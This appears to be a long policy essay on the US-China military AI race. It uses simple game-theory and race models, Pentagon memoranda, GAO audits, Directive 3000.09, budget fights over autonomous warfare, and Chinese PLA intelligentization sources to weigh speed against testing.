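A simple game shows when the argument holds. Two states, A and B, each have a new AI system and must choose whether to field it early or test it fully first. Each cell in the table gives A's payoff, then B's. The numbers are illustrative. The letter *c* stands for the expected harm from failures in undertested systems, measured on the same scale.

| | B waits | B fields early |
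| --- | --- | --- |
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 − *c* |
| **A fields early** | 4 − *c*, 0 | 2 − *c*, 2 − *c* |

If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 4 − *c* by fielding early, so A gains from fielding early only when *c* is below 1. If B fields early, A gets 0 by waiting and 2 − *c* by also fielding early, so A gains from fielding early whenever *c* is below 2. B faces the same choices.

When *c* is below 1, each state does better by fielding early, whatever the other does. With *c* at 0.5, both field early and get 1.5, although both would get 3 if they waited. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the situation the competition argument describes. A promise to wait is worth little because each side would gain by breaking it.

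When *c* is between 1 and 2, each state prefers to do what the other does. With *c* at 1.5, A would rather wait if B waits (3 versus 2.5) and field early if B fields early (0.5 versus 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt or an assurance game. If A thinks B will field early with probability *p*, waiting is worth 3(1 − *p*) on average and fielding early is worth 4 − *c* − 2*p*, so A should wait only if *p* is less than *c* − 1. That threshold is 50 percent when *c* is 1.5 but only 20 percent when *c* is 1.2. Inspections or shared testing standards could make a large difference in this range, since each side would keep an agreement if it trusted the other to do the same.

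When *c* is above 2, both states wait. Even a state that is sure its rival will field early does better by waiting and letting the rival suffer the failures alone.

Hegseth's claim is weaker than it seems. If we assume China will field early regardless, the claim requires only that *c* be below 2. Someone could accept it and still think both countries would gladly wait if each could verify that the other was waiting.

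### More racers, and what they know about each other

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman presented a more general model, built at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The model describes a race to build the first extremely powerful AI, but they suggest it can apply to other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

In the model, *n* teams compete. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as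 a disaster. A high *μ* means capability matters much more than risk-taking.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *es*, so the expected gain is *εes*/*μ*. The expected loss is the added risk of disaster if the team wins, which is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or they choose complete safety if *μ* is at least *en*. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*.

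The next table uses the model's formulas, with *μ* set at 2, to give the probability of disaster in four races.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

As expected, more teams and more enmity raise the risk here. More surprisingly, knowledge also raises it, because a leader who sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions, while a team that knows nothing cannot tell that the race is close. But if skill matters greatly and each team knows only its own capability, additional teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Full knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when enmity and *μ* are both low.

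This result is compatible with the two-state assurance game, where better information could keep both sides waiting, because the two involve different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues consider knowledge of how capable a rival is, whereas a state in the assurance game needs to know whether its rival intends to wait. A government that wants to calm a rival should therefore probably reveal how it tests its systems and say less about how well they perform. Scharre similarly recommends voluntary openness about testing procedures.

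The model fits military AI only in part. It has one winner and one moment of victory, which might describe a race to build an AI that overwhelms every rival. It fits drones and targeting software poorly, because armies buy these year after year and several armies can have them at once.

### Escalation at machine speed

Speed seems to be the advantage that rivals can least ignore. Altmann and Sauer point out that a weapon reacts sooner if it does not have to wait for an operator's radio signal, so each side has a reason to remove the operator. They also expect cheap civilian parts to spread these weapons, as such parts have already spread small drones. The price of LIDAR, the laser sensor that self-driving cars use to map their surroundings, had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars by the time they wrote.

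Opponents of autonomous weapons fear both an arms race and crisis instability, in which the weapons themselves give leaders a reason to strike first or escalate before they have time to check what is happening. In the Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, opponents argue that no one could test in advance how two adversaries' swarms would react to each other. A milder example comes from stock markets, where automated trading has contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices plunge before people can intervene. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading. Scharre, who uses the same comparison, notes that no regulator can impose a circuit breaker on two states at war.

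Horowitz, who devised the theory of adoption capacity, wrote about this problem in a 2019 article, "When Speed Kills". GovAI's summary of his talk on the subject, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, lists arms races, crisis instability and wartime escalation among the possible effects of autonomous weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) explains how a fast conventional war could become a nuclear one. Leaders who fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision may adopt launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. They may also authorise commanders in advance to fire. Either policy leaves less time to discover a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that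 the system had malfunctioned.

Horowitz also gives the counterargument. Armed forces want systems that work, and leaders want to control escalation, so it is not obvious why they would automate nuclear warning. He thinks the deciding factor is a state's confidence in its second strike, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state with secure submarines has little reason to risk automation. However, AI might weaken that confidence by making submarines and mobile missile launchers easier to track. The danger of machine-speed escalation therefore looks greatest for states with small or vulnerable arsenals. Horowitz acknowledges that there is little evidence so far of how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems.

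### A race with no finish line

Scharre denies that military AI is an arms race. He uses a 1979 definition by Michael Wallace, under which an arms race requires two comparable rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year and arms-race growth above 10 percent. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. He adds that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that most private investment in it has nothing to do with weapons. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share of the Pentagon's budget at roughly 1 percent and called the contest between the United States and China an "adoption competition".

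These figures are less decisive than they look. Wallace's test concerns how fast spending grows, and a small share of a budget can grow very quickly. AI spending is also hard to count because the technology is general-purpose, as Scharre admits. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* claims that a careful choice of statistics can support any story about who is ahead. Defenders of fast adoption can also reply that their argument doesn't require an arms race in Wallace's sense. A rival's software could be dangerous even if it were cheap, and Scharre himself considers the security dilemma a good description of the competition.

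In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) dispute that a lead in military AI would last. They write that a race to the Moon has an end, whereas military AI is a continuing build-up in which rivals copy each other. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later, partly because o1 had shown that the approach worked. Like Gilli and Gilli, they accept that stealth aircraft are hard to copy. They also fear that talk of a race makes one more likely, since each side's investment looks aggressive to the other.

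Fast copying would change the two-state game. Suppose a state that waits while the other fields early gets 1 instead of 0 because it soon catches up, and the state that fields early alone gets 3.5 − *c* instead of 4 − *c*. For fielding early to be the better choice whatever the other state does, *c* must then be below 0.5. Once *c* exceeds 1, waiting is better whatever the other state does. States could therefore be more cautious.

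FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China's Diffusion Model* (2026) offers one answer to this, which is that the United States might gain an advantage by learning faster, integrating new systems faster and replacing whatever fails. A rival that copies last year's software would still be behind a force that improves every month. This is a serious answer because armed forces gain the relevant experience mainly by using their systems, but it supports frequent trials more than skipping tests. The other answer is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps to build its successor and a small lead keeps growing. Arbel and Tokson doubt that this would give a lasting advantage, since chips, factories and electricity would limit the leader and competitors would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. Their doubt is reasonable but unproven, and if they are wrong, the case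 for racing and the case for fearing the outcome both become much stronger.

### Accidents that hurt the adopter

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made the best-known case that rushing to adopt new technology can harm the state that does it. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), he accepts that the United States has good reasons to seek technological superiority but insists that superiority is "not synonymous with security". Superior weapons may deter attacks, but they do nothing to prevent accidents. Other states soon acquire the same technology, often with lower safety standards, and complex systems can interact in more ways.

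Danzig also doubts that keeping a human in the loop will prevent many accidents. *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), a Breaking Defense interview with him, explains that operators see the battle through the same computers they are supposed to check. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air-defence system misidentified a British jet as hostile, its operators did not override the decision in time, and both crewmen died. The US Army then ordered its Patriot batteries off automatic mode. One unit misunderstood an order and switched the mode back on, and an American pilot died.

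Such failures could also start a war. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, names a collision at sea as one of the most likely triggers of a conflict between the United States and China. In the two-state game, *c* covers only the harm that a state does to itself. If each early deployment also harms the other state by an amount *d*, a state loses *d* whenever its rival deploys early, regardless of its own choice. Accidents that spill across borders therefore make the race more harmful but don't change either state's best choice.

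Defenders reply that delay has victims too, and that armed forces accept accidents in order to stay ready. Scharre reports that accidents caused almost a third of the deaths of American service members between 2006 and 2020. In his memorandum, Hegseth promises rapid iteration in which "failure accelerates learning". That is plausible for a drone that crashes on a test range, but a false missile warning in a crisis may leave no time to learn. Danzig, for his part, says that nobody can reliably estimate the risks. If so, he cannot show that *c* is above 2, just as Hegseth cannot show that it is below.

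Uncertainty favours one of the two sides, however, because organisations tend to underestimate their own risks. Scharre cites the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster as a case in which institutional pressure distorted an organisation's view of danger. If both states believe that *c* is 0.5 when it is 2.5, both field early and each gets −0.5, which is worse than being left behind.

His main military example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash in April 2000, killing 19 people. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline. The Osprey shows that militaries cut corners on testing, but the pressure came from Washington, not from competition with a rival's aircraft. Some of what looks like a race between states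 may be bureaucratic haste, which no arms-control agreement would prevent.

### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay question how much militaries gain from AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they describe machine learning as a way to make prediction easier, where prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a picture is a tank. A decision also requires data, action and judgment, by which they mean deciding which outcomes are worth having and what to give up for them. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter to go with it. Similarly, easier prediction increases the demand for people who can decide what the predictions are for.

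Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that automation works best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics. Where goals are clear but data are poor, machines make targeting errors. Intelligence work often has plenty of data but requires difficult judgments, so people and machines have to share it. Strategy and command usually combine poor data with difficult judgments. Most combat is closer to command than to logistics, and the enemy has a strong incentive to keep it that way by poisoning data or changing tactics so that past data mislead. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect wars with AI to be longer and less decisive, whereas the competition argument depends on speed bringing quick victory. They restated their case in *Prediction and Judgment* (2021).

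Participants in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* raised the related objection that the American strategy assumes a lead in technology automatically becomes a military advantage.

Speed does decide the outcome of some tasks, as defenders of rapid adoption argue. A ship's crew under missile attack has clear goals, good sensor data and no time to deliberate. Work also worried about machines that make faster decisions "even if they're bad", and these might still overwhelm a slower but wiser opponent. An army that needs more human judgment to use AI well is not necessarily safe without AI. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before the Pentagon planned to use AI agents for everything from campaign planning to strikes. Such uses make prediction and judgment harder to separate in practice, though someone must still decide what a campaign is meant to achieve. Goldfarb and Lindsay's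 argument is stronger as a case against the idea that buying AI confers a decisive advantage than as evidence that a state can do without it.

### What the models leave open

The models show which beliefs make restraint irrational. A state should field AI systems early whatever its rival does only if the gain from being ahead exceeds the expected harm from failures. If the expected harm is somewhat greater than the gain, a state should field early only if it distrusts its rival enough. Anyone who says that competition leaves no choice is therefore making claims about the size of the gain, the harm from failures and the rival's intentions, and can be asked to defend each one.

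A model can't supply those quantities, because the modeller chooses the payoffs. Watching two states hurry wouldn't reveal them either, since both might field systems early because failures have minor consequences, because each wrongly expects the other to go first, or because officials on both sides have deadlines to meet. Verification could correct mistaken expectations, but it would do little about deadlines, and if failures had minor consequences, each side would still have a reason to cheat. *Artificial Intelligence: A Threat to Strategic Stability* adds that a state's beliefs about what AI can do may affect deterrence as much as what it can actually do. A government that wrongly thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma will act just as it would if it were right.

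## What American orders, budgets and audits show

American officials have published their views on the AI race, their orders to their forces and their spending plans, and congressional auditors check some of the results. Few militaries publish nearly as much, so the United States is the best place to see who pushes for AI and who resists it. The public record covers leaders' orders far better than what units did afterwards.

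### Maven and Replicator

Robert Work, the deputy secretary who worried about rivals' faster machines, set up Project Maven in 2017. Surveillance drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, and he wanted software to pick out the objects in it. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a GAO audit published on 14 October 2026, Maven identifies objects in images and video and alerts analysts to unusual activity in near real time. Maven began as an aid to intelligence staff, and the Pentagon later built its targeting network around it.

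A later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced the Replicator programme in August 2023. She promised to field several thousand cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months, mainly to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. By the deadline in August 2025, press reports put deliveries in the hundreds, far short of the goal, although Hicks had allowed less time than the services often need just to agree on what a new weapon should do. The Trump administration handed the work to a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

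The office responsible for AI policy also lacked a settled role and place in the department. In 2022 the Pentagon replaced its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center with a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Two years later the DoD Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, found that two key policy documents were still drafts and that people who had to work with the office were still unclear about its role. In August 2025 the office stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary and began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering.

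### The January memorandum

In his memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth called military AI a race and gave the Department of War deadlines, league tables and a way to bypass its own rules. The memorandum starts with seven "Pace-Setting Projects".

| Project | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| Swarm Forge | Combat units and technology companies try out ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | AI agents help with battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes |
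| Ender's Foundry | Faster simulation of combat against opponents who use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence leads to new weapons in hours instead of years |
| Project Grant | Deterrence relies on changing pressure instead of fixed deployments |
| GenAI.mil | Three million military and civilian staff get access to leading commercial models |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents take on administrative work |

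Each project has a single leader, who reports every month to the deputy secretary and the research chief. Hegseth gave the leaders six months to show a first version to users. He also gave every service, combatant command and defence agency 30 days to name at least three projects to follow the seven, and told the AI office to rank all of them by speed and impact. In late June, two weeks before the six-month deadline, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents that appears to be a product of Agent Network.

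A second order requires the department to be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and this ability is now a primary criterion in choosing suppliers. The rule makes sense for office work, where an old model is just less useful. It is harder to defend for software that helps choose targets, because a new model can fail in ways its predecessor did not, and a month is a short time to find those failures.

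Hegseth also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" under the research chief. The board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. His list of "blockers" includes restrictions on sharing data, testing and certification, slow contracting and hiring, and authorisations to operate (the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network). Testing and certification are the most consequential item, because testing is how the department learns whether a system works. In the two-state game, waiving a test saves time but increases *c*, the expected harm from failures. Waiving many tests may therefore turn a race worth running into one that both sides would do better to avoid.

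The memorandum also uses funding to encourage the use of AI. If an exercise does not make meaningful use of AI and autonomy, the Pentagon's cost-assessment director reviews its funding. The Pentagon decides which AI systems to keep funding mainly by measuring their use and "mission impact". Commanders thus have a reason to include AI in an exercise whether or not it helps, and staff have a reason to log in. Hegseth did not ask for a separate count of errors or accidents, though "mission impact" could include them. If the Pentagon later reports that most of its staff use AI, that figure will partly reflect these incentives and will not show whether anyone's work improved.

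One further order, to write an "any lawful use" clause into AI contracts, set up the Pentagon's disputes with AI companies.

### Resistance that looks like delay

These documents show leaders repeating orders, but almost nothing in them shows an officer refusing to adopt AI. In January Hegseth gave the services 30 days to hand over data catalogues that the department had first required in May 2021. He also required anyone who denies the AI office's request for data to justify the denial to the research chief within seven days, presumably because such denials were common. Some denials may protect a unit's independence, and others may protect secrets or the quality of the data, but the memorandum does not distinguish between them.

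The services can act independently because Congress gives them their own budgets. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has little guarantee that the research they fund matches his priorities, according to a GAO audit covered in Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon’s Tech Czar Warned of Innovation Mismatch by Watchdog* (2026). The services also do not have to learn from one another's purchases. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* recommended that the Pentagon start requiring officials to collect lessons from the AI systems they buy, and the Pentagon agreed.

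The October audit gives the closest view of individual projects. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including every service except the Coast Guard, and asked each about one AI project. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. GAO warned against generalising from the survey, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's summary of the audit. The answers are still revealing because they came from people building the systems.

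Six of the ten officials said their teams had found risks in using the systems in operations. That may be reassuring, since a competent team looks for risks and usually finds some. The other four projects perhaps deserve more attention. Four officials told GAO that their project's requirements did not match the department's six tenets of "responsible AI", which cover matters such as oversight and testing. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after it entered service. These gaps are harder to excuse, although most of the teams had taken at least initial steps towards the tenets and some projects were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are not a formal instruction, so a team that ignores them breaks no rule.

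In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI Division, which was supposed to help these teams, but by February 2026 it had filled only three. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April. A council that was meant to share solutions between the services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because its organisers were busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. During those months, four parts of the department had problems that they thought the council could have helped with. In survey answers, the Marine Corps said it could not get responsible-AI tools on classified networks, and the Air Force said its suppliers would not reveal enough about how their models worked.

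The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing shortage. It had carried out neither by 22 October, but eight days is too short a time to show whether it will. However, its officials had earlier told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the AI office was reorganising.

This reflects a disagreement over whether safeguards slow adoption at all. In its 2022 plan, the Pentagon argued that responsible AI would speed adoption because soldiers will use a system sooner if they trust it. GAO still takes that view, as does Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same as AI that works in operations. Hegseth's memorandum treats many of the same safeguards as obstacles. One could test these views by comparing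 how quickly units received carefully tested and lightly tested systems, and how long they kept using them. GAO's ten projects are too few for that, so both views rest on plausibility. The 2022 view seems stronger for weapons, where one well-known failure can make a whole force reluctant to use a system, than for software that drafts reports.

### Fewer people to test weapons

The Pentagon also cut staff at the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees trials of new weapons under realistic conditions and is independent of the services that buy them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. He expected to save $300 million a year. The office sent six rounds of layoff notices before a government-wide pause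 in November 2025, after which staffing partly recovered.

GAO studied the effects of the cuts in June 2026. The office had 173 weapons programmes on its list in 2025, and the remaining staff had to take on more of them, some in fields they did not know. They told the auditors that this raised the risk of soldiers receiving weapons with undocumented faults. They also feared that the services would use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid some tests. The staff had an interest in criticising the cuts because their colleagues had just lost their jobs, but GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reached a similar conclusion, that the cuts limit how broadly and deeply the office can oversee testing. Neither the staff nor the report identified a weapon that failed because of the cuts, which would be hard to do because undocumented faults tend to appear only in use.

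### How Directive 3000.09 works

The loss of testers matters most for autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon's policy on them, Directive 3000.09, relies heavily on testing. The directive sets conditions for designing these weapons and adds a review by senior officials, but it does not ban them.

If the Army wanted a loitering munition that searches an area and attacks any vehicle matching a stored profile, three officials would have to approve the project before formal development began. The Congressional Research Service lists them as the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer. Engineers would then have to build the munition to meet the policy's standard of appropriate levels of human judgment.

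The Army must then test whether the munition works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The munition must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request instructions from the operator. The operator must be trained, and the controls must be easy for a trained person to understand. If the software changes, for instance through continued learning, the Army must test the munition again.

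Before the Army can field the munition, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. At both stages, two of the three approving officials are civilian appointees, and the Army's own leaders are not among the three. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

The directive excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not itself a weapon. It therefore does not cover the AI agents in the Pentagon's new targeting network, unless the department accepts Bondar and Mande's argument that software which assigns targets is a weapon.

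The public knows little about how the review works in practice. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons or is doing so. Laws passed for fiscal years 2024 to 2026 require the Pentagon to tell Congress more. It must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, send them a yearly report on the approval and deployment of such weapons until the end of 2029, and notify Congress of any waiver. But there is no public count of approvals, refusals or waivers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review has stopped bad weapons, delayed good ones or hardly ever taken place.

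The January memorandum is difficult to combine with these requirements. A supplier that updates a weapon's AI model within 30 days of each new release would have to repeat the tests after every update. Because the directive is a policy and not a statute, a literal reading of Hegseth's order would let the Barrier Removal Board waive parts of it, even though the directive allows only the deputy secretary to waive senior review. It is unclear whether Congress would be told of such a waiver, because the duty to notify covers waivers issued under the directive. No public document shows that the board has tried to waive any part of the directive.

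### An update that nobody has published

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. It was part of a wider order to the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 8 June 2026). The deadline was 3 September, but no new version had appeared publicly by early December.

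The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a text and not published it. The law requires it to inform the defence committees of a change, but not the public. In a recent precedent, the Joint Staff revised its targeting doctrine in April, but the revision became known only when Bloomberg reported on it in June.

That doctrine is the best available hint of where policy is heading. According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future predicts a shift from systems in which a person starts each action to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms of the loitering-munition example, the human would move from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

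When asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official described current practice and the doctrine concerns the future. But the official's assurance is stricter than Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to approve each attack, so the Pentagon could abandon the practice without changing its policy.

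### From $225 million to $54 billion

The largest sign of the administration's intentions is its fiscal 2027 request of roughly $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over from Replicator. The request is some 240 times the group's fiscal 2026 budget of about $225 million.

Almost all of the group's money appears to have depended on budget reconciliation, an unusual procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The administration sought $350 billion of its $1.45 trillion defence request this way, and the other $1.1 trillion through the annual spending bills, which need some Democratic votes in the Senate. The reconciliation part included $53.6 billion for drones, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, which nearly matches the group's total.

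The Pentagon argued that reconciliation suits large, one-time investments. Appropriators in both chambers, then under Republican control, disliked the method. The House committee called it "risky and uncoordinated" and pointed out that the Pentagon would have to keep buying the same things every year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* makes the same objection to "one-time infusions of cash". It also criticizes the Pentagon for being slow to buy innovative technology, so the senators were not defending old weapons against new ones. Their objection applies especially to cheap drones, which soldiers lose quickly and whose designs go out of date. A force that buys a huge stock in one year may be left with obsolete drones and idle factories.

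Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into their regular bill. They added $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, about 13 times its 2026 budget but less than 6 percent of what the administration wanted. Both chambers must pass the bill and the president must sign it before any of this money is granted. Three of the four defence committees had marked up their versions by August, according to *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026), but Congress left for the November elections without settling either half of the request.

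The midterm elections made the $54 billion less likely. Democrats won both chambers, leaving Republicans only a few weeks to use reconciliation on their own. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warned in mid-November that the risk of a year-long stopgap law had risen. Such laws generally hold programmes to the previous year's spending and bar new ones, which would leave the group much closer to $225 million than to $54 billion. In early December President Trump insisted that his defence total could not be cut, while Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* appeared beside a headline that reconciliation seemed to have hit a dead end. Congress had by then apparently granted none of the $54 billion, so the figure was still a request rather than American spending on autonomous weapons.

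### A command named after Agincourt

Congress was already considering a separate headquarters for robotic warfare when Hegseth announced his own. *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the Senate Armed Services Committee had included one, led by a four-star general, in its version of the annual defence policy bill. Section 917 of that draft would give the command its own budget line, dedicated career paths and the authority to run operational tests. The model is Special Operations Command, which Congress created in the 1980s over the Pentagon's objections because lawmakers thought the services neglected their commandos.

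Hegseth announced a similar Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. He set up Project Agincourt to build it and put two men in charge, both reporting directly to him. Owen West is a Marine Corps veteran and former energy trader who had been running the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to technology companies. Max Strasiser is a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who has developed uncrewed systems for special forces. Neither is an admiral or a general, which fits Posen's account, in which civilians work through mavericks, better than Rosen's, in which senior officers lead change.

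The name is a poor fit for Hegseth's argument. He described the longbow as a new technology that beat "legacy armor", but English archers had already used it to defeat French knights at Crécy in 1346, almost seventy years before Agincourt. In Horowitz's terms, the longbow cost little money but demanded a great deal of organisation. Rivals found it hard to match the supply of archers, who needed years of practice to draw a heavy bow and shoot it well. If the battle has a lesson for the Pentagon, it is that training and keeping people matters more than buying drones.

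The project's leaders seem to have understood part of this. In a 30 November memo that Vincent obtained, West and Strasiser planned to instruct the services on careers in robotics on 4 December, discuss new legal powers with Congress by the end of the month, and send President Trump a candidate for commander by 7 January. The command should reach initial operating capability on 1 October 2027.

It is uncertain how much power the new command will have. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs authorisation in law. National Law Review says that the president can establish one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, as he did with Space Command in 2019, but that control over budgets and purchasing may require legislation. National Law Review's account is more specific and has a precedent. Even if the president can create a command without new legislation, a command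 without its own money would have to persuade the services to buy what it wants. For now the services keep most of the purchasing funds, and the project's office can only recommend moving them.

The Army at least moved quickly. On 1 October, the day after Hegseth's announcement, its acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered it to create a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and to put a single executive in charge of buying autonomous systems. He wants the Army to field autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and obstacle-breaching machines by fiscal 2028. The quick response may show enthusiasm, but the Army may also be making sure that it, and not a new headquarters, controls the robots its soldiers will use.

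Congress had not passed the defence policy bill by early December. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) had described a year of public disagreement between lawmakers and the Pentagon, and the command became part of that dispute. The Senate's section 917 has no counterpart in the House bill, and Defense Daily reported that support looked tenuous after signals from the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the policy and spending bills together, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. A spending dispute could therefore delay the policy bill too. If Congress does not legislate, West and Strasiser wrote, the defence secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

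He will still need the Senate to confirm a four-star commander. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Jack Reed, a Democrat, as next in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. In September Reed and two other senators complained in a letter that agencies had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and he has called for Congress to write clearer limits on military AI. The Pentagon's deadline for choosing its candidate is four days after the Democrats take over the committee.

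## What Chinese sources and other states' programmes show

Hegseth's case for speed depends on how close Chinese forces are to fielding AI systems without full testing. American delay could be dangerous if they are about to do so, but the Pentagon has more time than his memorandum allows if they are still buying prototypes and arguing about data. China publishes nothing like GAO's audits, so outsiders have to rely on official plans, military newspapers and journals, and Chinese units' procurement notices.

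### Intelligentized warfare

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Communist Party. Xi Jinping, the party's leader, also chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. The PLA divides its modernisation into three overlapping stages, described in testimony by CNAS (2024). Mechanisation supplies modern ships, aircraft and vehicles, and informatisation links them through networks. Intelligentization adds AI and other new technologies, such as quantum computing. In an intelligentized war, AI would help with everything from finding targets to supply and command.

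Xi told the PLA to speed up intelligentization in 2017. A defence white paper discussed it in 2019, and the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a doctrinal text, called it a "new military revolution". The five-year plan for 2021–25 also included it. The next plan, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026, again gives it priority, according to the defence publisher Janes. Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* notes that the plan's military section is the first under Xi to refer to unmanned and intelligent warfare and to military data.

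The PLA hopes to win by paralysing an enemy's communications, sensors and command posts instead of destroying its forces one by one, and it wants to use AI to find the weak points. Kania (2025) writes that the PLA long took its ideas about command from American and other NATO forces as it tried to catch up with them. It now regards AI as an opportunity to challenge their dominance.

These documents show that AI is a priority but give little detail about how the PLA would fight. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) observes that the PLA has published no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and deliberately keeps the definition vague. The vague definition also lets almost any unit present its purchases as obedience to Xi.

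### What the PLA tries to buy

Procurement records are better evidence than doctrine because a unit has to choose what to spend its money on. The main studies of these records come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, starting with *Harnessed Lightning* in October 2021. CSET's researchers searched more than 66,000 records from March to December 2020 and analysed 343 AI contracts, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Over a third of the contracts were for intelligent and autonomous vehicles, including drone swarms. The PLA bought command systems and automated targeting software least often, and most of what it bought in those areas seemed designed to help people decide. Most of the 273 suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010.

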